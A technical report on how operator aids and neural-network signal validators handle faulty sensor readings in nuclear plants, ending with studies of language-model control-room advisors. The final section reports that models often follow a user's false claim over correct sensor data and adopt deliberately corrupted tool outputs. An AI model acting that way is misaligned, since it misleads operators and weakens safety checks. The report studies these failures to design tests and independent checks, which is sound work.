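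The time limits were rough assumptions made after discussions with experts. Kang and Jang (2006) later presented the method in a journal article, *Application of condition-based HRA method for a manual actuation*. The method treats information as either available or unavailable, but a false but plausible reading may be worse than a missing one, because the operator has no reason to look elsewhere. To count a diagnostic aid, an analyst could add a condition in which the sensors give a false reading and the aid's advice agrees with it. In the worked example, the operator's error probability in that condition would be 50 percent instead of 5 percent.

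### How one false reading affects a diagnosis

A different approach is to model how an operator weighs conflicting readings. Kim and Seong (2006), in *An analytic model for situation assessment of nuclear power plant operators*, used Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. For each plant state x and reading y:

P(x given y) = P(y given x) × P(x) / P(y)

The operator starts with a probability for each possible state and raises it if a reading fits that state. The model also allows for failed instruments, so one contradictory reading lowers a state's probability without ruling it out.

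In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, Lee, Kim and Seong (2008) applied the model to a broken steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the water that drives the turbine. In their scenario, all the pressurizer pressure sensors had also failed, so the reactor did not shut down automatically. The modeled operator starts with odds of about 10,000 to 1 against a broken tube and assumes any instrument has a 0.08 percent chance of being stuck at its normal value and a 0.01 percent chance of having failed high.

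With these figures, a rising reading that fits a broken tube but not normal operation, such as radiation in the turbine's steam supply, brings the odds of a broken tube to about even. A second such reading from another instrument raises them to about 10,000 to 1. The stuck pressure reading then lowers them to about 8 to 1, and a third supporting reading raises them to about 80,000 to 1. The operator can therefore reach the right diagnosis despite the false reading if the other instruments work and the operator looks at them.

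In *An Analysis on Possible Effects of Instrument Faults on Situation Assessment*, Kim and Seong (2005) simulated 37 plant states and recorded whether each of 31 indicators rose, fell or stayed the same. Of the 666 possible pairs of states, 11 differed in only one indicator, so one state could look like the other if sensors of that type failed together. One such pair was a stuck-open relief valve and an open safety valve. Kim and Seong judged qualitatively that the risks were not significant, partly because operators could check other information. They considered only one type of sensor failing at a time, but a lost power supply could hide several differences at once.

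In *Development of a Situation Assessment Model of a Nuclear Power Plant Operator*, Kim and Seong extended the model to 44 plant states and suggested that it could also serve as the basis for a fault diagnosis system. Such an aid could consider every indicator, while a busy operator might look at only a few. But if the aid and the operator used the same indicators and expected the same patterns, they would tend to confuse the same accidents, so their agreement would be little evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

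### How reliable does the aid have to be?

Lee and colleagues also estimated whether an aid would help the operator. Their formula for the probability of a correct diagnosis is:

P(correct) = b × [f + (1 − f) × q] + (1 − b) × f × r

Here b is the probability that the operator would be right without help, and f is the probability that the aid is right. An operator who is right rejects wrong advice with probability q, and an operator who is wrong accepts correct advice with probability r. Lee and colleagues had no measurements of q or r, so they assumed 50 percent for skilled operators and 30 percent for novices.

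If q and r are both 50 percent, the formula implies that the aid helps only if it is wrong less often than the operator. At 30 percent, the aid has to be wrong less than about half as often as the operator, because a novice is more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis and less likely to correct a wrong one.

Their full model also included other errors, such as misreading a gauge or skipping a step. It gave these probabilities that an operator with analog gauges would fail to shut down the reactor:

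| Aid's reliability | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.74% | 2.33% |
| 99.9% | 1.40% | 1.81% |
| 99% | 1.66% | 2.21% |
| 95% | 2.92% | 3.81% |

Both operators were more likely to fail with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time than with no aid. Lee and colleagues described the work as a feasibility study and called for experiments. They modeled a single operator, but a real control room has a crew whose members might question the advice.

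There is a more serious problem with the aid's reliability. Lee and colleagues assumed the three values in the table and apparently did not make them depend on the failed pressure sensors. Yet an aid that is right in 99.9 percent of all accidents could be wrong in most of those with this particular fault. Suppose that it misdiagnosed 80 percent of them, as in the worked example. In their model, a skilled operator without an aid recognizes the broken tube 99.2 percent of the time. By their formula, bad advice would reduce this to about 60 percent:

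0.992 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.008 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

The aid might do much better if it gave enough weight to the other instruments. An analyst can find out by running it on simulated accidents with the pressure sensors failed, then repeating the test for other groups of sensors that share a power supply or a pipe. The analyst can then enter each result in the fault tree beside the corresponding sensor failure, instead of using one average reliability for every accident. Measuring how often operators reject wrong advice is harder, because it requires simulator tests with crews who don't know which instruments have failed.

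## Do neural networks make bad inputs easier or harder to catch?

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. Researchers have used neural networks to validate signals from nuclear plants and to diagnose accidents. A network that validates signals can catch small errors in instruments that have no duplicates, as long as the plant is running much as it did when engineers collected the examples. A network that diagnoses accidents can be more fragile. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (Choi and Lee, 2020) describes one that identified every simulated accident in its test set when the sensors were healthy, but was right only 83 percent of the time when one sensor was faulty.

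### Learning how signals move together

Most learned models for signal validation are auto-associative, meaning they take in a set of readings and try to reproduce it. Engineers train the model on records of normal operation, from which it learns how the readings rise and fall together. The model then estimates what each new reading should be. A large residual, the difference between the reading and its estimate, suggests a fault. *Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for NPP Instrument Channels* (Ma, 2007) compares three methods of this kind.

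Principal component analysis is the simplest. It finds a few weighted sums of the signals that account for most of their variation, for example 90 percent, and rebuilds every reading from those sums:

ŷ = yPP′

Here y is the list of readings, each with its average subtracted and the result divided by its normal spread. ŷ is the list of estimates, P holds the weights, and P′ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The method is quick and its results are easy to interpret, but it assumes the relationships between signals are linear.

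An auto-associative neural network can also learn curved relationships. The readings pass through five layers of nodes. The middle layer, called the bottleneck, has the fewest nodes, so the network has to compress the readings into a few underlying quantities and rebuild them from those rather than copy its inputs to its outputs.

The multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory, stores examples of past plant states and compares each new set of readings with them:

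ŷ = D(D′ ⊗ D)⁻¹(D′ ⊗ y)

Each column of D is one stored state, y is now a column of readings, and ⊗ stands for a measure of similarity. The estimate is a weighted combination of the stored states, with the most weight on those closest to the new readings.

The NRC's 2006 review of on-line monitoring, written by University of Tennessee researchers, found practical differences between the methods. Neural networks start from random weights, so two networks that fit the training data equally well can give different estimates on new data. Networks are also slow to build. In a 2002 comparison, one took three days to develop, while a method called non-linear partial least squares took half a day and performed about as well. MSET needs no lengthy training, and engineers can extend it by adding stored states, but its results depend on which states and similarity measure they choose. The review concluded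 that using a method correctly mattered more than finding the best one.

### Spillover between two signals

A learned model can make a healthy sensor look faulty, as Tylee's pressurizer filter did. Suppose a model covers only two signals, the reactor's power and the rise in temperature of the water passing through it. On the scale that principal component analysis uses, zero is a signal's average and one is its normal spread. If the two signals always rise and fall together, each gets a weight of 1/√2, and the formula reduces to an average:

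estimate of either signal = (power reading + temperature reading) / 2

| What has happened | Readings | Estimates | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power really has risen | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| The power sensor reads 2 too high | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| The temperature sensor reads 2 too low | 0, −2 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

The model correctly ignores the real change in power. But it produces the same two residuals whichever sensor fails, so they can't be used to tell which one is at fault. The parity vector has the same ambiguity with two instruments. The model's calculation is a parity check whose weights come from past data instead of an engineer's knowledge of what each instrument measures.

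Adding related signals reduces the problem. With ten equally related signals, an error of 1 in one of them moves every estimate by only 0.1. The faulty sensor then has a residual of 0.9 and each healthy one a residual of −0.1. The NRC's review measures a model's robustness by dividing the change in a signal's estimate by the error in its reading. In this example, this ratio falls from 0.5 with two signals to 0.1 with ten. A ratio above 1 would mean the model magnified the error.

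Unrelated signals add noise to the estimates. According to the review, most models therefore cover fewer than 30 closely related signals. A signal that isn't closely related to any other is hard to check. In a test Ma describes, principal component analysis monitored 16 measurements from a simulated steam generator and found five of six faults. It missed a drifting water level sensor because no other measurement followed the level closely.

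Models that cover different kinds of measurement can sometimes detect failures shared by identical instruments, which comparing those instruments with each other would miss. The one example in the NRC's review is a group of pressure transmitters at Millstone 3 in 1987, which all drifted in the same direction as oil slowly leaked from their sealed sensing modules.

If four of the ten signals in the example drifted upward by 1 together, every estimate would rise by 0.4. The four faulty sensors would have residuals of 0.6 and the six healthy ones −0.4, so the faulty sensors would still have the largest residuals. If six drifted together, the faulty sensors would have residuals of 0.4 and the healthy ones −0.6, and the program would flag the four healthy sensors instead. A shared fault can therefore cause a learned model to flag the wrong sensors too, although the fault has to affect more of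 its inputs.

### PEANO and other plant trials

The best-known neural system for this work is PEANO (Process Evaluation and Analysis by Neural Operators), which the Halden Reactor Project in Norway introduced in 1995. A single network may not represent a plant well at every power level, so PEANO first sorts the training data into groups of similar operating conditions, using fuzzy clustering so that a plant state can belong partly to more than one group. Each group has its own auto-associative network, and the program combines the networks' estimates according to how well the current readings fit each group.

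At Halden's boiling water reactor, PEANO monitored 29 sensors with five networks trained on a year of data. According to the NRC's review, it detected several measurement anomalies as well as drifts that researchers had added. In a 1997 test, Électricité de France supplied 14 signals from a large pressurized water reactor and inserted the faults itself, and PEANO detected them. This test is better evidence than one in which developers choose their own faults, though the faults were still artificial.

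Ma also reports results with real faults. On data from a US plant, PEANO detected a drifting steam flow sensor a month before the plant did. At Crystal River, MSET found a pressurizer level instrument that was responding too slowly about three months before the operators did. MSET also showed the effect of deposits in a feedwater flowmeter, whose reading had risen 1.1 percent above the model's estimate after 240 days. None of these results includes the number of false alarms over the same period, so they don't show how much unnecessary work the methods would cause.

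PEANO can handle only a limited number of signals with a single model. *Large-scale signal reconstruction for sensor monitoring and diagnostics in nuclear power plants* describes how researchers extended it to thousands of signals by using an ensemble, a collection of models whose outputs the program combines. An ensemble can reduce the effect of one poorly trained model, but if none of the training data includes a pipe break, every model may be wrong in the same way when a pipe breaks.

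The same limit applies to combinations of different methods. A patent, *Neuro-parity pattern recognition system and method*, describes a program that compares each sensor with two estimates, one from a neural network and one from an MSET-type model. It runs a sequential probability ratio test on each estimate's residuals and a parity-space check on all three values. The program issues a warning if two of these three tests indicate a fault, and a failure alarm if all three do.

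The inventors tried this on 25 signals from Crystal River. They added a drift to one steam generator level signal that grew to five standard deviations over 20,000 readings. The test on the MSET-type estimate detected the drift almost immediately, and the test on the neural network estimate detected it after about 3,000 readings. The parity check took about 11,000 readings, by which point the drift had reached 2.75 standard deviations. The conditions were favorable because the MSET-type model's stored states came from the same record that the inventors added the drift to. Both estimates also used the same sensors as inputs, so they were not independent.

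### When an accident looks like a broken sensor

A model trained on normal operation can flag unfamiliar readings, but a large residual does not show whether the cause is a faulty sensor, a new way of running the plant, or an accident.

The accident at Three Mile Island shows how serious the confusion could be. As the plant lost cooling water, the level in its pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. Suppose, for illustration, that level and pressure rise and fall together in normal operation, and that a two-signal model has learned this pattern. If the scaled readings in the accident were 3 and −3, the model would estimate both signals as their average, zero, which is a normal reading.

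Operators could still look at the original readings if the program only raised an alarm, but replacing the readings with its estimates would remove the evidence of the accident from the display and from any diagnostic aid that used the data. A larger model would not necessarily do better, since an accident can change dozens of signals at once.

The number of large residuals is one clue to whether a sensor is faulty or the plant has changed. A single faulty sensor usually produces one large residual, while a change in the plant tends to produce several. But spillover can spread a sensor fault across many signals, and a failed power supply can affect many sensors. A local change in the plant may also affect only one sensor, as when the open port at the MIT reactor affected a single neutron detector.

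PEANO therefore has a separate module that rates the reliability of its estimates. According to the NRC's review, the module gives a low rating when several estimates are poor or the readings fall outside the range of the training data. A low rating is safer than identifying a sensor as faulty, but the system may not provide usable estimates at the start of an accident. The module also can't guarantee a warning, because every reading can be within its usual range while the combination is new.

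Engineers can retrain a model when the plant starts to operate differently, but they have to be sure that the new data are sound. If a sensor has already drifted, the model will learn the drift as normal and may flag the sensor as faulty after technicians have repaired it.

### What the regulator required

In 2000, the NRC accepted the general idea of using on-line monitoring to decide when instruments needed calibration. It set 14 conditions for plants that wanted to calibrate their safety instruments less often, but did not review or endorse any particular algorithm. The 2006 review was meant to help NRC staff judge plants' applications. The conditions included requirements to:

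- distinguish instrument drift from a real change in the plant, or use other procedures to deal with the difference
- include the model's uncertainty in the limits for acceptable drift
- exclude instruments that normally operate near the top or bottom of their range, unless the plant could justify including them
- isolate the monitoring equipment from the safety instruments
- test the whole system with known input signals before each scheduled check

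Under the industry's proposal, plants would still calibrate at least one instrument from each redundant group at every refueling, and each instrument at least once every eight years.

The requirement to include uncertainty could rule out a model even if its average error was small. When the sources of error are independent, the review calculates the largest acceptable difference between a reading and its estimate as:

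limit = √(D² + E² + C² − M² − S²)

D is the plant's allowance for sensor drift, E for the accuracy of test equipment, and C for the accuracy of calibration. M is the uncertainty in the model's estimate. S allows for having checked the instrument at only one operating point, since a sensor that is accurate at full power may be wrong at the value that should trigger a shutdown.

Suppose D is 1 percent of the instrument's range, E and C are each 0.5 percent, M is 0.8 percent and S is 0.3 percent. The limit is then about 0.88 percent. If M rises to 1.2 percent, the quantity under the square root becomes negative, and no reading, however close to its estimate, can show that the instrument's drift is acceptable.

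The value of M depends on how closely current conditions match the training data. The review describes formulas that calculate a new uncertainty for every estimate and increase it when the readings differ from the training data. It also describes simulations that produce one average figure for normal conditions. That figure stays the same when the plant moves outside those conditions, so it can make a poor estimate look precise. Averaging may be reasonable for a calibration check at steady full power, the use the NRC was considering, but a diagnostic aid needs its error bounds most when the plant is in an unusual state.

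### Accident classifiers with one bad sensor

A neural network that diagnoses accidents learns from examples, which usually come from a simulator because real accidents are rare. Choi and Lee used a simplified simulator of a 940-megawatt pressurized water reactor to produce 1,850 examples of nine kinds of accident and reactor shutdown. They trained and tuned the network on 1,397 and tested it on the other 453. The network received 41 measurements over 15 minutes. Its diagnosis counted as correct only if it ranked the right accident highest from 200 seconds until the end.

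They then added five kinds of fault to each of seven sensors, one sensor at a time. The sensor either drifted up or down, at two or ten times its rate of change, or stuck at zero. This made 15,855 tests in all.

| Faulty sensor | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.47% |
| Coolant flow from a steam generator | 93.20% |
| Pressurizer pressure | 92.98% |
| Steam generator water level | 87.55% |
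| Temperature of water returning to the reactor | 83.05% |
| Containment pressure | 68.65% |
| Radiation in the secondary system | 60.04% |
| All seven sensors together | 82.71% |

The radiation sensor mattered most because it helps distinguish a broken steam generator tube from other leaks. Its faults caused 905 wrong diagnoses, but only 180 of the tests with this sensor involved a broken tube, so at least 725 of the errors were in other accidents. In those cases, a false reading apparently led the network away from a diagnosis that the other 40 measurements supported.

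The analysis does not separate the results by type of sensor fault. A simple range check might catch a sensor stuck at zero, but a slow drift is much harder to detect. Basic validation could therefore prevent most of the errors if they came from stuck sensors, but the network would need better protection if they came from drift.

Choi and Lee tried two ways to repair the data. Both use a neural network from their earlier work that gives each sensor a consistency score, which is about 1 when the sensor is healthy. If the score falls below 0.7, the system treats the reading as missing. The first method starts with the last good reading, gradually moves that value toward the sensor's average, and reduces its influence on the diagnosis. This raised accuracy to 96.75 percent. The second method estimates the missing reading from the other measurements using random forests, which average the predictions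 of many decision trees. It restored accuracy to 100 percent but took about nine seconds.

The perfect score calls for some caution. There were 3,171 repair tests, one for each combination of the seven sensors and 453 accidents, while the tests with faulty data had five for each combination. This suggests that Choi and Lee removed each sensor's data and did not repeat the repairs for every kind of fault. If so, the result shows that the other measurements contained enough information to identify these accidents once the faulty sensor had been identified, but not how often the detector would identify that sensor correctly and in time. In Choi and Lee's earlier work, detection took an average of 140 seconds.

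The accidents in the training and test sets also came from the same simulator, and the researchers added the sensor faults afterward. A random forest can estimate a missing measurement very accurately if the simulator always relates the measurements in the same way, but those relationships may not hold as closely in a real plant. Choi and Lee acknowledged that they tested only one sensor fault at a time and did not include operators' actions, which would change the measurements during a real accident.

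### Noise, gaps and unfamiliar accidents

Researchers can also make a network more tolerant by training it on damaged data. To do this, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percent to simulated readings. Because such noise scatters readings around the correct value, it does not prepare a network for a sensor that always reads too high or has stopped responding.

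*Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to reconstruct clean, complete readings from noisy ones with missing data. The network, a denoising autoencoder, compresses each accident into 128 numbers, which a separate program uses for the diagnosis. The gaps in the training data each lasted 20 seconds and together covered up to 40 percent of the readings.

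The task was to find the location and size of a break in a reactor's coolant pipes from 38 measurements over 100 seconds. For location, the best version of the two-stage method scored 0.927 on a scale that combines missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect. The best network that diagnosed the break directly from damaged readings scored 0.662. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because there were only two possible locations, the pipe leaving the reactor and the pipe returning to it. The two-stage method also reduced the typical error in estimating the size of the break by almost 90 percent.

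These results show that repairing the data separately from the diagnosis can help a great deal. But Li and colleagues tested their method on the same 356 simulated accidents they had used for training, with new noise and gaps. They argued that this was fair because no damaged record appeared twice. The test shows that the method can tolerate new damage to data from familiar accidents, but it can't show how the method would handle a new accident. The researchers also filled the gaps with zeros, which made them easier to recognize than a false but plausible reading.

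A classifier such as Choi and Lee's also cannot flag an unfamiliar accident, because its probabilities for nine known categories always add up to 100 percent. If the repair system's detector discarded a correct reading because it was unlike the training examples, the random forest would replace it with a value typical of a known accident. The classifier might then be more confident in the wrong answer. The Ohio State program had a similar weakness when it changed conflicting readings to fit its diagnosis.

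Some classifiers can detect when an accident is of a type they were not trained on. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 example by Yang and Kim. A harder test for a diagnostic aid would combine an unknown accident with a faulty sensor. The aid would have to report that the accident was unfamiliar and identify the faulty reading, without dismissing the other unusual readings as faults.

### Learned or physical relationships?

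Physical models can spread errors too. The NRC's review gives the example of a pipe that carries two units of flow and splits into two branches with one unit each. If the meter on one branch reads 1.2, the readings no longer balance. A program that gives all three meters equal weight would restore the balance by adjusting the readings to 2.07 for the main pipe, 1.13 for the branch with the faulty meter and 0.93 for the other branch. The total error would grow from 0.2 to 0.27, and two correct readings would become wrong.

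The physical relationship still has an important advantage over a trained model because it holds even at flow rates the plant has never experienced. As long as the pipe isn't leaking or filling up, the flow in must equal the flow out. A model trained only at full power has little data about low flow. It may have learned that both branches always carry about the same amount, which would stop being true if someone closed a valve, even though the balance equation would still hold.

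Learned models are more useful where engineers have no reliable equation, or where writing one for every instrument would take too long. They can use dozens of signals whose relationships nobody has described in detail, and they automatically account for how a particular plant normally runs. They are therefore well suited to finding slow sensor drift during months of steady operation. During an accident, their estimates are less trustworthy than a simple energy or mass balance whose assumptions still hold.

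Before a learned estimate replaces a reading, engineers can check it against a physical balance. When Crystal River lost instrument power in 1980, so many instruments failed that a learned model might not have reconstructed the true temperatures. A heat balance would have ruled out any estimates in which the water gained no heat.

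## Which lessons hold for language-model advisors?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and replies in text. As a control-room advisor, it could read instrument values, alarm logs and manuals together and answer an operator's questions in plain language. It would therefore receive kinds of evidence that earlier diagnostic aids never had to check. Some developers of nuclear prototypes run plant data through a physics-based validator before it reaches the model, while others send the model the readings as they arrive.

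### How plant data reach the model

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues at Texas A&M University, 2025) describes three connected loops of piping with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the equipment, predicts how the loops will behave. When an operator types a question, the software reads the sensors, calculates the heater power, writes the values as a labeled list, and sends the list and the question to OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of these steps checks whether the values are believable.

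Their main example shows why that matters. The operator asked about raising the electrical output to 1.89 kilowatts (kW), and the software gave GPT-4o the twin's predictions for that output, including a heater power of 5.33 kW. The heat balance from the MIT reactor, flow times heat capacity times temperature rise, can check those predictions if the loops contain water:

| Loop | Predicted flow | Predicted temperature rise | Heat carried |
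|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.1275 kg/s | 8.33°C | 4.4 kW |
| Secondary | 0.1228 kg/s | 6.40°C | 3.3 kW |
| Tertiary | 0.1018 kg/s | 5.80°C | 2.5 kW |

In the twin's predictions, more than half of the heat is lost between the heaters and the tertiary loop, although the pipes are insulated. The testbed counts 45 percent of the heat in the tertiary loop as electricity, so the predictions imply about 1.1 kW, 42 percent less than the 1.89 kW requested. Lim and colleagues report this shortfall as an error in the twin. GPT-4o's answer didn't mention it and recommended the control rod position that the twin had predicted. A short program could have checked the heat balance before GPT-4o answered and marked the predictions as inconsistent.

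GPT-4o also described the idle loops as cooler than expected and suggested that heat transfer was inadequate, but the expected temperatures were for a power level the facility had not yet reached. A model can draw the wrong conclusion from correct values if it compares them with predictions for a different operating state.

Lim and colleagues also inserted anomalies such as negative flow rates. They report that the model flagged these correctly but give no counts. A simple range check would catch a negative flow. A flow reading 15 percent too high would be a harder test.

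Argonne National Laboratory put signal validation before the language model. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that uses analytic redundancy. PRO-AID calculates residuals from energy, mass and momentum balances and looks for the fault that would produce the observed pattern of zero and nonzero residuals. Its developers call its analytic measurements "virtual sensors."

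The researchers tested the system on a loop of liquid sodium. Operators added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became nonzero. Three came from copies of the same heat-transfer equation, each with a virtual sensor in place of a different healthy thermocouple. These substitutions did not remove the discrepancy, and the complete pattern of residuals matched only a fault in the altered thermocouple. GPT-4 then correctly explained which sensor had failed and why the other possible faults did not fit.

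GPT-4's comments on the sensor data themselves were less convincing. It cited a rising average and standard deviation as signs of trouble in the faulty thermocouple, but it reported the same trends in a healthy one and concluded that the sensor was "operating normally." Both conclusions were right, and the change in the faulty sensor was more sudden, but an operator could not easily have used the explanations to tell the two cases apart. The residuals gave a much clearer reason. The example also involved only one large fault in one sensor.

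Argonne National Laboratory now describes a version of PRO-AID that automatically removes a failed sensor and recalculates the virtual sensors without it. Another AI model can convert a plant's piping diagram into the input file PRO-AID uses to build its equations. This saves work, but if the model misreads a connection, the validator will compare healthy sensors using the wrong physical relationship. Engineers would need to check the converted diagram before relying on the residuals.

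In other prototypes, the language model comes after a neural classifier. *NuHF Claw* (2026) feeds 33 measurements from a reactor simulator into a classifier. The classifier's diagnosis starts language-model agents that help operators follow procedures. If a false reading causes a wrong diagnosis, the agents may receive the wrong accident name without the reading that caused it. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a model that builds diagnostic diagrams from plant documents and chooses which tools to run. The model did well on 60 test questions, but these tested whether it understood the request, not whether the plant data were sound.

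### Can a model combine its own diagnosis with another?

An advisor will often have to choose between its own reading of the data and the output of a specialized program. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) measured how well seven models did this, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, divided equally between normal operation and five faults.

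Each model received a numerical summary of 52 plant variables and had to choose one of the six conditions. It answered once without help, then again with the same prompt to measure how often its answer changed by chance. It then answered with one line added to the prompt, giving the diagnosis of a specialist, a simple statistical classifier trained on other runs.

On average, the models were right 64.67 percent of the time without help and 77.43 percent with the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone was right 83.33 percent of the time, so a plant would have done better using only the specialist. The difference between the specialist and the advised models was 5.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 12.0.

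Kim's counts give this breakdown of the 1,050 answers:

| Who was right before they were combined | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

The 140 missed corrections are the main problem. In almost half of the cases where the specialist could have corrected the model, the final answer was still wrong. Harmful acceptances, in which a model gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice, were much less common (15 of 99). In 14 of those 15, the specialist had diagnosed a fault in a plant that was running normally. Always choosing correctly between the model and the specialist would have given the right answer in 974 cases, or 92.76 percent.

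The averages don't show that two of the models responded to advice in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted about 97 percent of the useful corrections but kept only 3 of its 12 correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers and accepted none of the 15 useful corrections. On its own, Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist, so ignoring the advice did no harm on average, but the model gained nothing from it.

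Changing the instructions mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other:

| Condition | Final accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources and not defer automatically | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same, with the model's earlier answer included | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Original prompt, different specialist (84.0% accurate alone) | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

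More reasoning didn't clearly solve the problem either. In four models, a higher reasoning setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but combined accuracy by only 2.2 points, and the 2.2-point gain could have been due to chance.

The prompt may have caused some of the missed corrections, because it described the specialist's diagnosis as prior information rather than as physical evidence. Kim also chose a specialist that disagreed with the models often enough to study, so the possible gain from combining them may be smaller elsewhere. The test did not include faulty sensors, which could mislead the model and the specialist at the same time.

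Physical information helped in another of Kim's experiments, on vibration data from machine bearings. Some prompts included the frequencies at which each kind of defect should appear and the strength of the vibration there. With this information, the share of cases the models could already diagnose but got wrong after bad advice was about 25 percentage points lower on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem, which added no new physics, had no clear benefit. These results are a reason to give an advisor calculated checks, such as a heat balance, along with neatly arranged readings.

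### When the user contradicts the sensor

Operators also tell an advisor what they believe is happening. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tests what models do when a person's claim conflicts with correct sensor data. In one example, a smartwatch's motion readings show that its owner is walking, but the owner claims to be sitting at a desk.

They tested four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 576 conflicts involving physical activity, smart homes and health. When identifying an activity from numerical readings, the models followed the user's false claim in 88.8 to 100 percent of cases. The larger models did not avoid the problem. The effect was weaker when the meaning of the sensor information was more obvious than that of a list of motion measurements.

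Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent numbers. Adding sensor readings to a prompt changed the models' internal calculations, but mostly in ways that had little effect on which answer they chose. When the researchers changed the calculations in the directions their theory identified as relevant, they reversed 80.2 percent of the wrong decisions, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent for random changes.

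Their correction method raised accuracy on the activity conflicts from at most 1.6 percent to between 21.9 and 27.5 percent. With four possible answers, random guessing would score 25 percent. The correction made the models follow the false claim less often, but they still weren't good at reading the sensors.

The leading commercial models are much larger, so these results may not apply to them. But a plant might choose a small model to keep its data on site. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave this reason for testing a 31-billion-parameter model that runs on one workstation. The model passed 8 of 14 past exams on reactor fundamentals after extra training and with access to reference handbooks. Those exams test engineering knowledge, so a model could pass them and still accept a false claim about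 a valve.

The operators at Three Mile Island believed that the relief valve was closed. If they had told this to a language model that tends to favor operators' statements over sensor readings, it might have discounted the temperature and pressure readings that indicated an open valve. Always favoring the sensors would also be dangerous. A model that did so would have scored perfectly in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the sensor was always right, but it would fail if an operator correctly reported that a gauge was broken.

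### Corrupted outputs from other software

Advisors that call other programs face a further risk because a program can return a wrong result without an error message. Kim describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that models received from searches, computer code and other models. The models tested often adopted the corrupted result, sometimes even after detecting that it conflicted with other information. An advisor that can detect conflicts therefore also needs a way to keep the bad value out of its final answer.

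Finding the cause afterward is also hard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, inserted ten types of fault into software in which several AI agents cooperated on tasks such as writing database queries. The faults included delays, misdirected requests and altered tool outputs. Given only the record of a faulty run, the best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8 percent of cases. Smaller models did so in 13.6 to 19.2 percent.

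They expected altered outputs to be among the hardest faults to recognize, because an altered output can look normal unless it is compared with output from a clean run. A plausible but false sensor reading is hard to recognize for the same reason, but a plant often has a second sensor or a heat balance to check it against. There may be no comparable check for a search result or a summary of a maintenance log.

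### Which lessons carry over?

The lesson about **independent checks** applies well to language-model advisors. The sodium-loop test shows that a physics-based program can identify a bad sensor before a language model explains it. Asking the model a second time is a much weaker check. In one of Kim's examples, Qwen 3.8 gave the same wrong diagnosis in both unaided attempts and kept it after the specialist gave the right one. A different language model might help, but it would receive the same false values if it read the same prompt.

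**Quality tags** are easy to add to a prompt. The software could write "level 82 percent, suspect: disagrees with flow balance" instead of "level 82 percent." But engineers would have to test how each model responds to the wording. Kim's seven models all received the same description of the specialist's advice, yet one accepted nearly all of the useful corrections and another accepted none. Operators at Kewaunee were also unsure about the label "FAIL." The tag should stay attached to any conclusion that depends on the value, as it did at McGuire.

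**Abstention**, or declining to diagnose when the evidence is too weak, should also carry over, but there is less evidence for it. Kim's models had to choose one of six conditions, and those tested by Zhang, Qin and Chen one of four answers, so neither study measured whether a model would abstain when it should. Lim and colleagues report that GPT-4o asked for more information in ambiguous situations, but they give no numbers. A fixed rule is easier to test. For example, the software could withhold any diagnosis that requires the pressure if the pressure reading has failed. But if such a rule makes the advisor abstain too often, operators get no help in accidents it could have diagnosed.

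**Tests with inserted faults** carry over most directly. *AgenticTwin* (2026), in which a language model explains an anomaly detector's output, generated its test questions from artificial anomalies in real weather-sensor data. For a nuclear advisor, engineers could run the same simulated accident with healthy sensors and then with one false reading, repeating each run to measure how much the answers vary by chance. They should also compare the advisor with the diagnostic program it relies on. In Kim's test, comparing only with the unaided models would have shown a gain of 12.8 points and missed the 5.9-point loss against the diagnostic program.

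**Parity checks** carry over only in part. They need known relationships between the readings, and error bounds. Temperatures and flows in a prompt meet both conditions, and so do numbers that a language model calculates from them. Most text does not:

| Input | What software can check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | Agreement with other sensors or a physical balance | Little, if engineers know the error bounds |
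| Alarm or maintenance log | Times, order of events and agreement with measured values | A way to calculate an entry that nobody made |
| Manual or procedure | Whether it is the current version for this plant | An equation that links the text to the plant's state |
| Operator's statement | Agreement with instruments, and what the operator actually saw | An error bound on memory or judgment |
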